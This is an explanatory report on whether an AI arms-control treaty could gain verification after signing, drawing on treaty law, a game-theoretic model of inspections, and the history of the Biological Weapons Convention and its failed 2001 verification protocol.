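# Can an AI treaty signed without verification acquire it later?

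## What verification is and how a treaty can gain it after signing

States use arms control treaties to limit or give up certain weapons or military activities. Some treaties specify in the signed text how members will check on one another, while others contain little more than a ban and leave the checking for later. Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI). Methods for checking what a state does with AI are immature, so there is a case for agreeing on the rules first and working out the checks afterwards. The danger is that members never agree on the checks, and nobody can test whether they are keeping their promise.

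Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that where verification is weak, a state has less to fear from cheating, more reason to cheat before its rivals do, and a better chance of getting away with it. But Baker also found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. That is some encouragement for anyone who wants to sign a treaty now and add verification later, though a treaty with no verification doesn't have a weak system to build on.

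### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

Verification is the agreed process that the parties to a treaty (the states it binds) use to judge from evidence whether the others are keeping it. Monitoring is gathering that evidence. Enforcement is what happens to a party that breaks the treaty.

Suppose two neighbouring countries agree to keep tanks out of a strip of land along their border, and each monitors the strip by photographing it from space. The photographs show blurred shapes, which one government calls tanks and the other calls tractors. The countries have monitoring without verification, because they never agreed how to settle such a dispute. If they add a joint commission that studies the photographs and rules that the shapes are tanks, they have verification. They may still lack enforcement if the treaty leaves open what the injured side may do next. Enforcement can also exist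 without monitoring or verification, as when one country cuts off trade on suspicion alone. A commission with the authority to judge, but no photographs and no right to visit, could not verify compliance in practice.

Evidence can come from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, used without the other side's help. It can also come from declarations, which are states' formal reports of their relevant facilities, materials or activities, or from on-site inspections by foreign or international inspectors. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit requested by a party that suspects another of a violation. Managed access rules let the host hide unrelated secrets while still letting inspectors check what they came to check. A treaty that relies on many inspections may need an inspectorate, a standing international body with the staff and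 the legal right to carry them out.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, sets the default rules for enforcement after a serious breach. In a two-party treaty, the other party may end or suspend the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, and a single party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as secret rearmament might. These remedies are of little help if nobody can establish that a breach took place.

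Verification can also lapse while a treaty continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), Russia announced that it would no longer take part in verification under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty remained in force until February 2026.

### Three timings

Negotiators can write verification into the treaty before signing, including its rules and its inspecting body. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, with its inspectorate, is the standard example. Negotiators can also defer verification but accept a duty to negotiate it, as they did in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose members without nuclear weapons undertook to conclude inspection agreements. Or they can defer it without accepting that duty, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention, which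 states signed in 1972 without inspections.

A duty to negotiate does not guarantee an agreement, since governments can meet for years in good faith and still fail to reach one. But it gives a state that wants verification an obligation to cite when another state refuses to talk. Without that duty, the first state would have to rely on persuasion even to get a first meeting.

### The legal routes

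A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. This rule, also in the Vienna Convention, affects every way of adding verification later.

The most direct way is to amend the treaty's text. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, every party must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may take part in the decision and the negotiation. The amendment binds only the parties that join it, and the original text still governs their relations with the rest. If ninety of a hundred members add inspections, those ninety may inspect one another, while the other ten keep their original obligations and do not have to admit inspectors. Negotiators can change this default by writing into the original treaty that, for example, a two-thirds vote will bind every party.

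A protocol is a further treaty attached to the first, and it binds only the states that accept it. Legally, two or more parties may modify a treaty among themselves, even if others object, when the treaty allows it. They may also do so when the treaty does not prohibit the change, provided that the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties or undermine the treaty's purpose. Inspections that some parties agree to among themselves should usually meet these conditions, since they take nothing from the others. In practice, however, all the parties often draft a protocol together under the consensus rule, which allows a decision only when no party objects. One government can then block the text before any other has the chance to accept it.

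The parties can also use a power already in the treaty. If the treaty authorises a conference of the parties or a governing council to adopt inspection rules, that body can add verification without a new treaty. The treaty's voting rule determines who must agree. The decision can bind even members that voted against it, because they accepted the power when they joined. A weaker option is for the parties to agree on how to read an existing clause. Later interpreters must take that agreement into account, but it could hardly create an inspectorate if the treaty does not provide for one.

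States can also add verification by negotiating a successor treaty. If all the old parties join and intend the new treaty to govern the subject, the old one ends. If only some join, they follow the new treaty among themselves and the old one with everybody else. Starting again lets states redesign any part of the agreement, but it also lets their opponents try to change the original ban.

A state that does not want inspectors can therefore usually stay out, and it may well be the state that the others most want to inspect. They can impose inspections on it only if the treaty already contains a power to require them or an amendment rule that binds dissenters. Otherwise, inspections depend on consent, which governments are often unwilling to give.

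### Why states avoid verification

Fear of cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state that intends to comply could let the others inspect it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such a state often refuses because inspections can reveal more than whether it is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

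Their model has one state that could arm and another that watches it. A deal must meet two requirements. The watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating does not pay. And the access must not reveal so much that the watcher would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the first requirement is:

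[λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and t is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, G is what the cheat gains if it succeeds (compared with its position once the deal collapses), and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit. With the invented values S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, the watcher needs a detection chance of about 0.38 if λ is 0.2, and about 0.71 if the technology lets a cheat move faster and λ rises to 0.3.

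That figure is the minimum level of access. The second requirement sets a maximum, and a deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. When it is higher, negotiating over inspection rules cannot produce a deal, because any level of access is too weak for one side or too dangerous for the other. The model also implies that if inspections gave away no secrets, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

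Iraq is the starkest historical case in Coe and Vaynman. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

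Between the world wars, by contrast, the naval powers limited their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain, for example, did not want anyone to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Countries can check compliance with a treaty without inspections if the banned object is large and slow to build.

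The ceiling and the floor can also change. In talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union rejected them, and American officials later decided that they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round, the Americans asked for access to a single missile factory, where a sensor could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. This is good evidence for the theory because the rivals and the missiles stayed the same while the access rules changed, but it is not a clean test because the Soviet leadership also changed.

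Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives that kind of political change a larger role. When domestic upheaval makes a hostile government's intentions harder to judge, its rival may decide that a deal is worth the risk only with heavy monitoring. If so, the best time to add verification may be during that uncertainty, which may be brief.

### What the technology changes

The heights of the floor and the ceiling depend partly on what states want to limit. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, describe technologies by two variables, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies to AI. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell banned activity from permitted activity. When it is low, inspectors need to look harder, so the floor rises. Integration is how deeply the technology reaches into civilian and military life. The ceiling falls when integration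 is high, because inspectors will see more that is unrelated to the treaty. A missile silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from ordinary industry. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold many trade secrets.

Daley places the large computing clusters that train AI models between the two. Thousands of specialised chips, with their power supply and cooling, are hard to hide, but one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. If a treaty set a compute threshold, a limit on the number of operations used to train a model, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload to confirm that a training run stayed below it. The inspector could then learn from this information how a company organises its most valuable work.

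Daley also describes a cycle that can sustain itself. Fear of espionage limits the access a state will grant, limited access leaves doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access. Techniques that confirm compliance and disclose nothing else would break this cycle, but Daley calls it conjecture whether they would work against a hostile state. Waiting is therefore a gamble for an AI treaty that defers verification, because better techniques would increase how much verification is possible, but the spread of AI through armies and economies would reduce it, perhaps sooner.

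### How many treaties have no checks

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden released a database of arms control agreements in 2024 and have extended it since, as the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* explains. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, used it to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

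- verified compliance, where an independent body has access and can confirm what states report;
- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks;
- consultation, where parties can raise concerns but have no binding procedure;
- no oversight.

Nearly 40% of the agreements fall in the last group, more than in any other. States made 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START.

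The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and its top category seems looser than the definition, since it includes the INF Treaty, under which the Americans and Soviets inspected each other without an independent body. The total also depends on what one counts. Vaynman, for example, finds about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. But the drop after the 1990s is too steep to be explained by differences in categorization.

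*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), by a second team at the same event, scores 31 of the agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. START I, the American-Soviet missile treaty of 1991, scored highest at 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The scores depend on weights the team chose. Treaties with many members had weaker verification than two-party ones even where the weapons were equally dangerous, which is discouraging for a global AI treaty. However, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reports that tougher inspection does not shrink a treaty's membership. This finding may not hold for AI, because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules. It also leaves out treaties that governments never concluded because they could not agree on inspection.

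The count of 128 agreements classifies treaties but does not track whether they gained verification later, so the share without oversight does not measure how often states have managed to add it.

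## The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best-known treaty whose members have tried and so far failed to add verification after signing. It bars its 189 members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs and toxins for which they have no peaceful use. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. The negotiators knew it lacked verification. Officials in London and Washington had concluded that inspections either could not work or would cost too much.

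### The British plan

In the 1960s the main rule on biological weapons was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of germs and poison gas in war but let states make and store both. Several states also kept the right to retaliate in kind. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, explains that this reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first.

Talks on a fuller ban covered chemical and biological weapons together and produced no agreement. In the summer of 1968, Fred Mulley, a British minister, proposed that the disarmament committee in Geneva separate the two and start with biological weapons, where he expected faster progress.

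Inspection already looked like a serious obstacle. The United Kingdom Mission to the United Nations (1967) had told an academic who proposed a germ warfare treaty that the Soviet Union could not possibly accept the inspections it would need, and that the United States would probably reject anything weaker. The first American response to Mulley was consistent with this prediction, as the delegation in Geneva wanted to delay drafting until a working group had studied whether verification was possible.

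Britain got around the obstacle by leaving routine inspections out of its July 1969 draft, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reprints. The draft instead gave states two ways to complain. A state that believed another had attacked it with biological weapons could go straight to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. A state that suspected another of making the weapons had to go to the Council, which would decide whether to order an investigation.

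The difference matters because each of the Security Council's five permanent members (now the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) can veto its decisions. Britain wanted the Council to pass a companion resolution in advance, giving the Secretary-General standing authority to investigate complaints of use. Once it passed, no permanent member could have blocked such an investigation.

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) explained its reasoning that October in a letter to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who was campaigning against these weapons. The official who wrote it said that Britain had never thought verification possible, did not claim that the draft provided it, and preferred an unverified ban to no ban. An investigation of secret production might well fail even if nobody vetoed it, because the culprit could destroy the evidence before anyone arrived. Still,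 the official thought it much easier to check a charge about particular people in a particular place than to confirm that nobody anywhere was breaking the rules. An attack would be easier to establish than secret production, since the pattern of disease would reveal it. States that expected exposure would be less likely to use the weapons and would have less reason to acquire them.

Mulley gave a similar answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1969). When a member asked whether the draft could allow action before a complaint, he replied that no advance inspection could guarantee that illicit manufacture was not taking place. That is true, but in Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections only have to make detection likely enough to deter cheating.

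### Nixon's renunciation and the superpowers' text

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. He said in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that their effects could be uncontrollable and might include global epidemics. He confined American work to defensive research, asked for plans to dispose of the stocks, and backed the principles of the British draft, which until then only Canada had supported. His written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) added that the United States would seek "necessary safeguards" in the draft and that its intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes.

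After the renunciation, the United States no longer had a biological arsenal to trade for inspections, and any treaty that bound other countries looked like a gain. Kissinger made this case to Nixon in 1971 in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. He wrote that on-site verification could not be effective without being extraordinarily intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR", and that the weapons were of "questionable utility". All the agencies therefore considered complaint procedures "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

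The inference introduced by "hence" is weak, because even the best available system can be inadequate, depending on how much the other side wants the weapons. American officials had judged what biological weapons were worth to the United States, which had a huge nuclear arsenal. The memorandum contains no evidence that Soviet planners had reached the same view.

The Soviet Union, along with many non-aligned countries, had long insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons. In March 1971 it proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, and on 5 August it and the United States submitted identical drafts. The shared text, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971), required all complaints, even those about an attack, to go to the Security Council. It no longer provided for an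 investigation by the Secretary-General, and it no longer expressly banned the weapons' use. Britain at first refused to sponsor it, according to a newspaper headline listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*.

Other governments also wanted stronger verification. Twelve non-aligned members of the Geneva committee argued in 1970 that it should combine national and international measures. The committee's report (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1971) lists ten delegations that suggested stronger procedures for ensuring compliance, among them Sweden, Japan, Nigeria and Britain. They gained one sentence, which allows states to consult through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations. The non-aligned countries did better on chemical weapons, where the final text commits the parties to seek an early agreement.

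Britain co-sponsored the revised draft in September. When a member of Parliament asked whether the government would try to restore the Secretary-General's role, the minister answered that the text was the "best available compromise in the circumstances" and that reopening it could jeopardise the treaty (Hansard, 1971). Governments began signing on 10 April 1972. Two weeks later, Poland, Britain and Yugoslavia asked the Council to adopt a resolution declaring itself ready to investigate complaints, but it never did (Kulaga, Crowe and Mojsov, 1972, *Letter dated 25 April 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*).

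In the 1980s, the UN General Assembly restored something close to the lost procedure, outside the treaty. It gave the Secretary-General a mandate to investigate reported use of chemical or biological weapons, but not their secret production.

### What the articles require

Other arms control treaties of the period had stronger provisions for verification. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that a Latin American treaty of 1967 created its own agency to oversee a nuclear-free zone, and that the American-Soviet missile agreements relied on national technical means, such as satellites. Satellites were little help in detecting biological weapons work, because a weapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory from above.

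Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, but it doesn't require a suspected state to admit visitors. Zanders (2018) notes in *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’* that review conferences later built a consultation procedure on Article V. Any party can now call a formal meeting of the members. Cuba called one in 1997, accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest, and Russia called one in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but neither meeting settled the dispute.

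Article VI lets a party that finds another in breach complain to the Security Council. The complaint must include all possible evidence, so the accuser needs much of the proof before an investigation can start. The parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens, but the Council does not have to open one, and a permanent member can veto an investigation. Arms Control Today adds that Article VI does not explain how an investigation would work.

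No state asked the Security Council for an investigation until 2022, when Russia did so after its consultative meeting. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* reports two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without a veto. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, writes that Council members did not find Russia's evidence convincing. The accusation was weak in this case, but under the same rules a permanent member could veto an investigation even if the evidence were strong.

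Under Article XI, any party may propose an amendment. The amendment enters into force once a majority of the parties accept it, but only for the states that have accepted it. No party had proposed one by January 2021, when Tuzmukhamedov was writing.

Article XII called for a conference five years after the treaty took effect to review how it was working. The parties have held review conferences regularly since. The review must consider new science and progress in the chemical weapons talks, but the article does not empower the conference to impose inspections or instruct it to negotiate them.

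Neither these four articles nor the rest of the treaty obliges anyone to negotiate verification. Article IX does oblige the parties to continue negotiating in good faith, but on chemical weapons. Two decades later they concluded a treaty banning them, with an inspectorate. Article IX doesn't fully explain that outcome, because governments had other reasons to want a chemical ban and the Cold War had ended by then. But the drafters of 1971 evidently knew how to write a duty to keep negotiating. They did not write one for verification because they thought the complaint procedure was the best they could get.

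### Sverdlovsk and the secret programme

The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975 while expanding the programme that the treaty banned. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, which ran weapons research and production behind a civilian pharmaceutical front. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

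In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. In March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva, the United States asked the Soviet Union to explain. Soviet officials again blamed the meat, and the conference made no finding. The United States never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

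Article V of the treaty gave the Americans the right to ask a question but not to check the answer. The Defense Intelligence Agency, an arm of the Pentagon, said breaches were extremely hard to identify because disease research for peaceful purposes is almost indistinguishable from research for weapons. Outside experts disagreed about Sverdlovsk for years. In the 1980s Meselson, the biologist who had received the Foreign Office letter, thought the meat explanation was plausible.

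Britain's abandoned procedure would not have settled the Sverdlovsk dispute either. Its automatic route was for states that believed another state had attacked them, and the Sverdlovsk victims were Soviet citizens. An American complaint would have been about illegal production, and the British draft also sent those complaints to the Security Council.

The decisive evidence came from people inside the programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a far larger effort than Western agencies had suspected. Britain and the United States pressed Soviet leaders in private, and in 1991 the two sides visited some of each other's laboratories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, toured the American sites, concluded the United States had no offensive programme, and left for America the following year.

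Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and said that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson then led a team to the city. Their 1994 study showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound on a single day. The team's visits and interviews traced the outbreak to the compound, which thirteen years of diplomacy had failed to do. The work was possible because a new government allowed it, but that government's openness did not last. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to exchange further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years over access to military sites.

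### Reports that nobody checks

The parties responded to the suspicions of the 1980s by asking one another for more information. In 1986 the second review conference created the confidence-building measures, a set of annual declarations. Their official aim, quoted in a 2025 United Nations briefing, is "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". States report on high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, among other things. In 1991 the third conference added declarations on vaccine factories, national laws, biological defence programmes and past offensive work.

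The commitment is political, not legal, and nobody verifies the returns. On Wan and colleagues' scale, this would at best be demonstrated compliance. The Soviet Union submitted returns from the early years but left out its weapons programme. Russia's 1992 declaration admitted past offensive work, though Western governments thought the declaration incomplete.

Until the 2020s, fewer than half of the members reported in any given year. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, found low participation, doubts about whether the returns were complete and accurate, and little analysis of what they contained. It also found that many returns were closed to outside readers, since each state decides whether to publish its own. At an August 2025 meeting covered by CBW Events, Daniel Feakes, head of the treaty's small support unit, reported that the number of countries filing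 was growing, especially those filing for the first time.

A declaration can still be useful because it gives other states something specific to ask about, and an inspectorate would need such a list as a starting point. But a government can submit a declaration that looks complete and leaves out whatever it wants to hide.

### Did the missing verification cause the cheating?

On a simple reading, the Soviet Union cheated because nobody could check. Coe and Vaynman's condition makes this precise. If a secret programme has no chance of being detected before it succeeds, t is zero, and a deal holds only if λS ≥ λG − k. With the invented numbers used earlier (λ = 0.2, S = 10, k = 1), that means G, the gain from successful cheating, can be at most 15. Washington made roughly this bet in 1971, judging that biological weapons were worth so little that nobody would bother to cheat. If Moscow put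 the gain any higher, it had an incentive to cheat.

The timing fits this reading, since the programme grew just after the Americans had disarmed. But the motive may have been less cynical. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States had faked its renunciation and was still arming. If they did believe this, inspections might have removed one motive for cheating as well as raising the risk of getting caught. Alibek changed his mind after visiting American laboratories, which supports this, but he is only one witness and was recalling events after he had defected.

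The case for signing without inspections is that no verified treaty that included the Soviet Union was available. The Soviet weapons programme was decades older than the treaty, and British diplomats had thought since 1967 that Moscow would never admit the necessary inspectors. Kissinger's memorandum shows that Washington did not want them either. If the West had insisted on inspections, there would probably have been no treaty, and the Soviet Union could have kept making the weapons without violating one. Inspectors might also have missed much of Biopreparat's weapons work because so much of it looked civilian.

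The reply better explains why the programme existed, while the first argument better explains how it lasted so long. The lack of verification probably did not make the Soviets want these weapons, but it did make cheating low-risk. It also left the Americans unable to resolve a well-founded suspicion from 1980 until the programme's own staff began to talk. If the treaty had included even a right to request a visit, Moscow would probably have refused, but the refusal would have been on record.

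An unverified ban can also cause harm that would not occur without a ban. Pearson (2004) recalls in *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions* that the treaty made Britain and the United States feel they could cut their biological defences, although it gave them no way to check whether the threat had gone. The Foreign Office did not take this risk into account in 1969 when it judged an unverified ban better than none.

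## The verification protocol that failed in 2001

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent ten years trying to add the verification its negotiators had left out. By the spring of 2001 they had a complete draft protocol that would have created an inspectorate. Most of the governments in the talks were ready to finish it, but the United States rejected it that July.

### Twenty-one measures

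In September 1991 the third review conference set up a group of government experts to study possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". This mandate avoided the political question of whether to have verification at all. The group, known as VEREX, was open to every member. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, chaired its four sessions in Geneva in 1992 and 1993.

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) covers 21 verification measures. Twelve were off-site, such as declarations, satellite surveillance and reading scientific publications. Nine were on-site, such as interviews, sampling, checks of key equipment and medical examinations. The experts considered how much each measure would reveal, whether it could tell banned work from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would expose commercial secrets.

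The group thought satellites had little chance of detecting a violation. Declarations would give inspectors a baseline, though a government was unlikely to declare anything illegal. No single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but some combinations, such as declarations followed by visual inspections, might do better. The group agreed by consensus that some of the measures would strengthen the convention. It did not propose a verification system, which was outside its instructions.

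The 1991 conference had also decided that a special conference would be held if a majority of members asked for one. According to a paper from the BWC Special Conference, a majority did. At this stage, unlike later, a few reluctant governments could not have stopped the process.

### From mandate to draft

The special conference met in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group, which was also open to all members. Its mandate, reprinted in Dando and Whitby (2025), was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures", and to draft proposals for inclusion, "as appropriate, in a legally binding instrument". The cautious wording suited both supporters and sceptics of verification because it let them negotiate without obliging them to reach an agreement.

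The United States had asked for firmer language. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) quotes the US proposal for a mandatory regime that included short-notice on-site measures. In 1996 President Bill Clinton told the UN General Assembly that the work should be complete by 1998.

Talks began in 1995, and in July 1997 the group moved to a "rolling text", a draft of the whole protocol that delegates revised at each session. Delegates put square brackets around disputed words, and the group attached a note that the text implied no agreement (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). By early 2001 the rolling text ran to 343 pages, and the hardest disputes were still in brackets. Tóth, who chaired this group too, had been consulting delegations privately since the summer of 2000. On 30 March 2001 he issued a 210-page "composite text" with his own compromise on every open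 point.

### What the composite text would have created

Tóth's text would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, with about 250 staff, an annual conference of all members and an Executive Council of 51. The protocol would have taken effect once 65 states had ratified it. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes three ways of checking on members: declarations, visits and investigations.

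Each member would declare its biological defence programme, its maximum-containment laboratories and certain other sites every year. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) describes thresholds for these other sites based on size and type of work. For example, a high-containment laboratory would have to be declared only if it was larger than 100 square metres and also made vaccines, did certain other production work or genetically modified listed germs. States that failed to declare would lose access to other members' declarations and could eventually lose their vote.

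The organisation could make up to 120 visits a year, including 60 to 90 to declared sites chosen at random. Teams would have at most four members, and the host would get two weeks' notice and decide what the team saw. Certain production plants, including those making drugs and antibiotics, would be exempt from random visits at least until the protocol's first review.

Investigations were for suspected violations. The votes needed from Executive Council members present and voting depended on what had aroused suspicion and where:

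| What a member asks to investigate | Rule in the Executive Council |
|---|---|
| Suspected use of biological weapons on its own territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Suspected use on another member's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it |
| A suspicious disease outbreak on its own territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
| A suspicious outbreak on another member's territory | Needs a simple majority in favour |
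| A suspected facility | Needs a simple majority in favour |

Like the British draft of 1969, these rules made it easier to investigate an attack than secret production. But no state could veto either kind of investigation. An American request to investigate the Sverdlovsk outbreak would have needed a majority of the council, where the Soviet Union would have had at most one vote.

### One suspicious plant

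Suppose a country declares a plant that makes cattle vaccine, and a neighbour notices that the plant's fermenters are far bigger than the declared work requires. The plant might first receive a random visit. If members had declared 1,000 sites (an invented figure) and the organisation made 90 random visits a year, the plant would have about a 9% chance of being visited in any one year and a 38% chance over five years, ignoring the limits on visits to each country.

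The neighbour doesn't have to wait for that. It can write to the host government, which has 20 days to reply, and then ask for a meeting. If the answers don't satisfy it, the head of the organisation can suggest that the host offer a "clarification visit". If the host makes no offer within 21 days, the council can vote to impose a visit, with seven days' notice. These steps may take about seven weeks, not counting the meeting and the vote. Up to four visitors then see what the host chooses to show them. They cannot take samples, and only the host may operate their cameras. The manager says, perhaps truthfully, that the company bought large fermenters because it plans to expand.

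The neighbour now requests a facility investigation. If all 51 council members vote, the request needs 26 votes in favour. The host must be notified at least 12 hours before the team lands and must provide access within 108 hours of that notice. Up to 25 investigators may stay for 84 hours. Under managed access, the host can cover sensitive equipment, close rooms it considers unrelated to the investigation and refuse sampling, but it must then make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in another way.

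Four and a half days is enough time to empty and sterilise a fermenter, so the investigators would have to look for evidence that is harder to remove, such as production records that don't match the equipment or staff who give inconsistent accounts. If they found a violation, members could recommend collective penalties or take the matter to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members would again have a veto.

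### Could it have caught a cheat?

The Ad Hoc Group met again on 23 July 2001. Over the first two days, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported the composite text as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July Ambassador Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced that the United States could not accept the text "even with changes".

Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, argued that the drafters had copied a method from chemical weapons control that does not work in biology. A limited number of plants make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because the materials are toxic and corrosive. States can declare them all, inspectors can visit them regularly, and an undeclared plant looks suspicious. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. Mahley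 estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites. Under the protocol, members would declare an almost arbitrary selection of such sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection, mostly in countries that were unlikely to be making weapons. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give accurate or complete information.

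The protocol's supporters did not dispute that it would leave out most sites, since Pearson and colleagues had expected a typical developed country to declare only tens of them. The disagreement was about the protocol's purpose. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, written shortly before the announcement, explains that the United States calls a treaty verifiable only if a violation can be detected, with high confidence, before it becomes a military threat. The protocol was meant to raise suspicions that intelligence agencies could then pursue. Mahley had told Congress much the same in September 2000, saying that greater transparency could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat".

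Rosenberg also cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, on how the protocol might do this. A government would prefer to hide a weapons programme inside a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting notice. If inspectors might visit that plant, the government would have to build a secret site, which is riskier and more complicated. This raises k, the cost of trying to cheat in Coe and Vaynman's condition, so visits could help even if they never found a weapon. With the invented values used earlier (λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 30), doubling k from 1 to 2 lowers the detection chance needed to deter cheating from about 0.38 to 0.25.

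This is the best argument for the protocol, but its exemptions weakened that argument. The composite text excused many pharmaceutical plants from random visits, even though Biopreparat had used a civilian pharmaceutical front. Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther, in *A Tough Call*, also thought the text would do more to strengthen compliance among willing states than to stop determined violators.

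Pearson and colleagues replied that the protocol should be compared with the convention on its own, and that by this comparison it was clearly better. But this does not answer Mahley's claim that even a small improvement would mean losing too many secrets.

### Secrets and the trial visits

The United States had the most extensive biological defence programme of any participant, and Mahley said it therefore had the most to lose. Declaration rules loose enough to protect that work would let a cheat hide behind them, while rules strict enough to expose a cheat would reveal too much about American defences. Companies also had secrets to protect, since a plant's capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and its layout can show how the owner keeps costs down. A company that used its right to withhold this information might look guilty, and a competitor could exploit that.

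Rosenberg answered that the United States already accepted more intrusive rules under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allowed challenge inspections anywhere, including at biological plants. The Food and Drug Administration and importing countries also regularly inspected American drug companies. Mahley had testified in 2000 that the effect of a protocol on American facilities "should be manageable".

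Several governments had tested whether inspections would compromise commercial secrets. During VEREX, the Netherlands and Canada held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pilot plant for pharmaceuticals. They reported that the access had not compromised commercial secrets. Rosenberg counts 12 more trial visits that governments reported during the protocol talks, half of them with more than one country taking part or with foreign observers. After every visit, the governments involved concluded that routine visits would increase confidence in compliance and that hosts could protect confidential information. The United States contributed no official trial reports.

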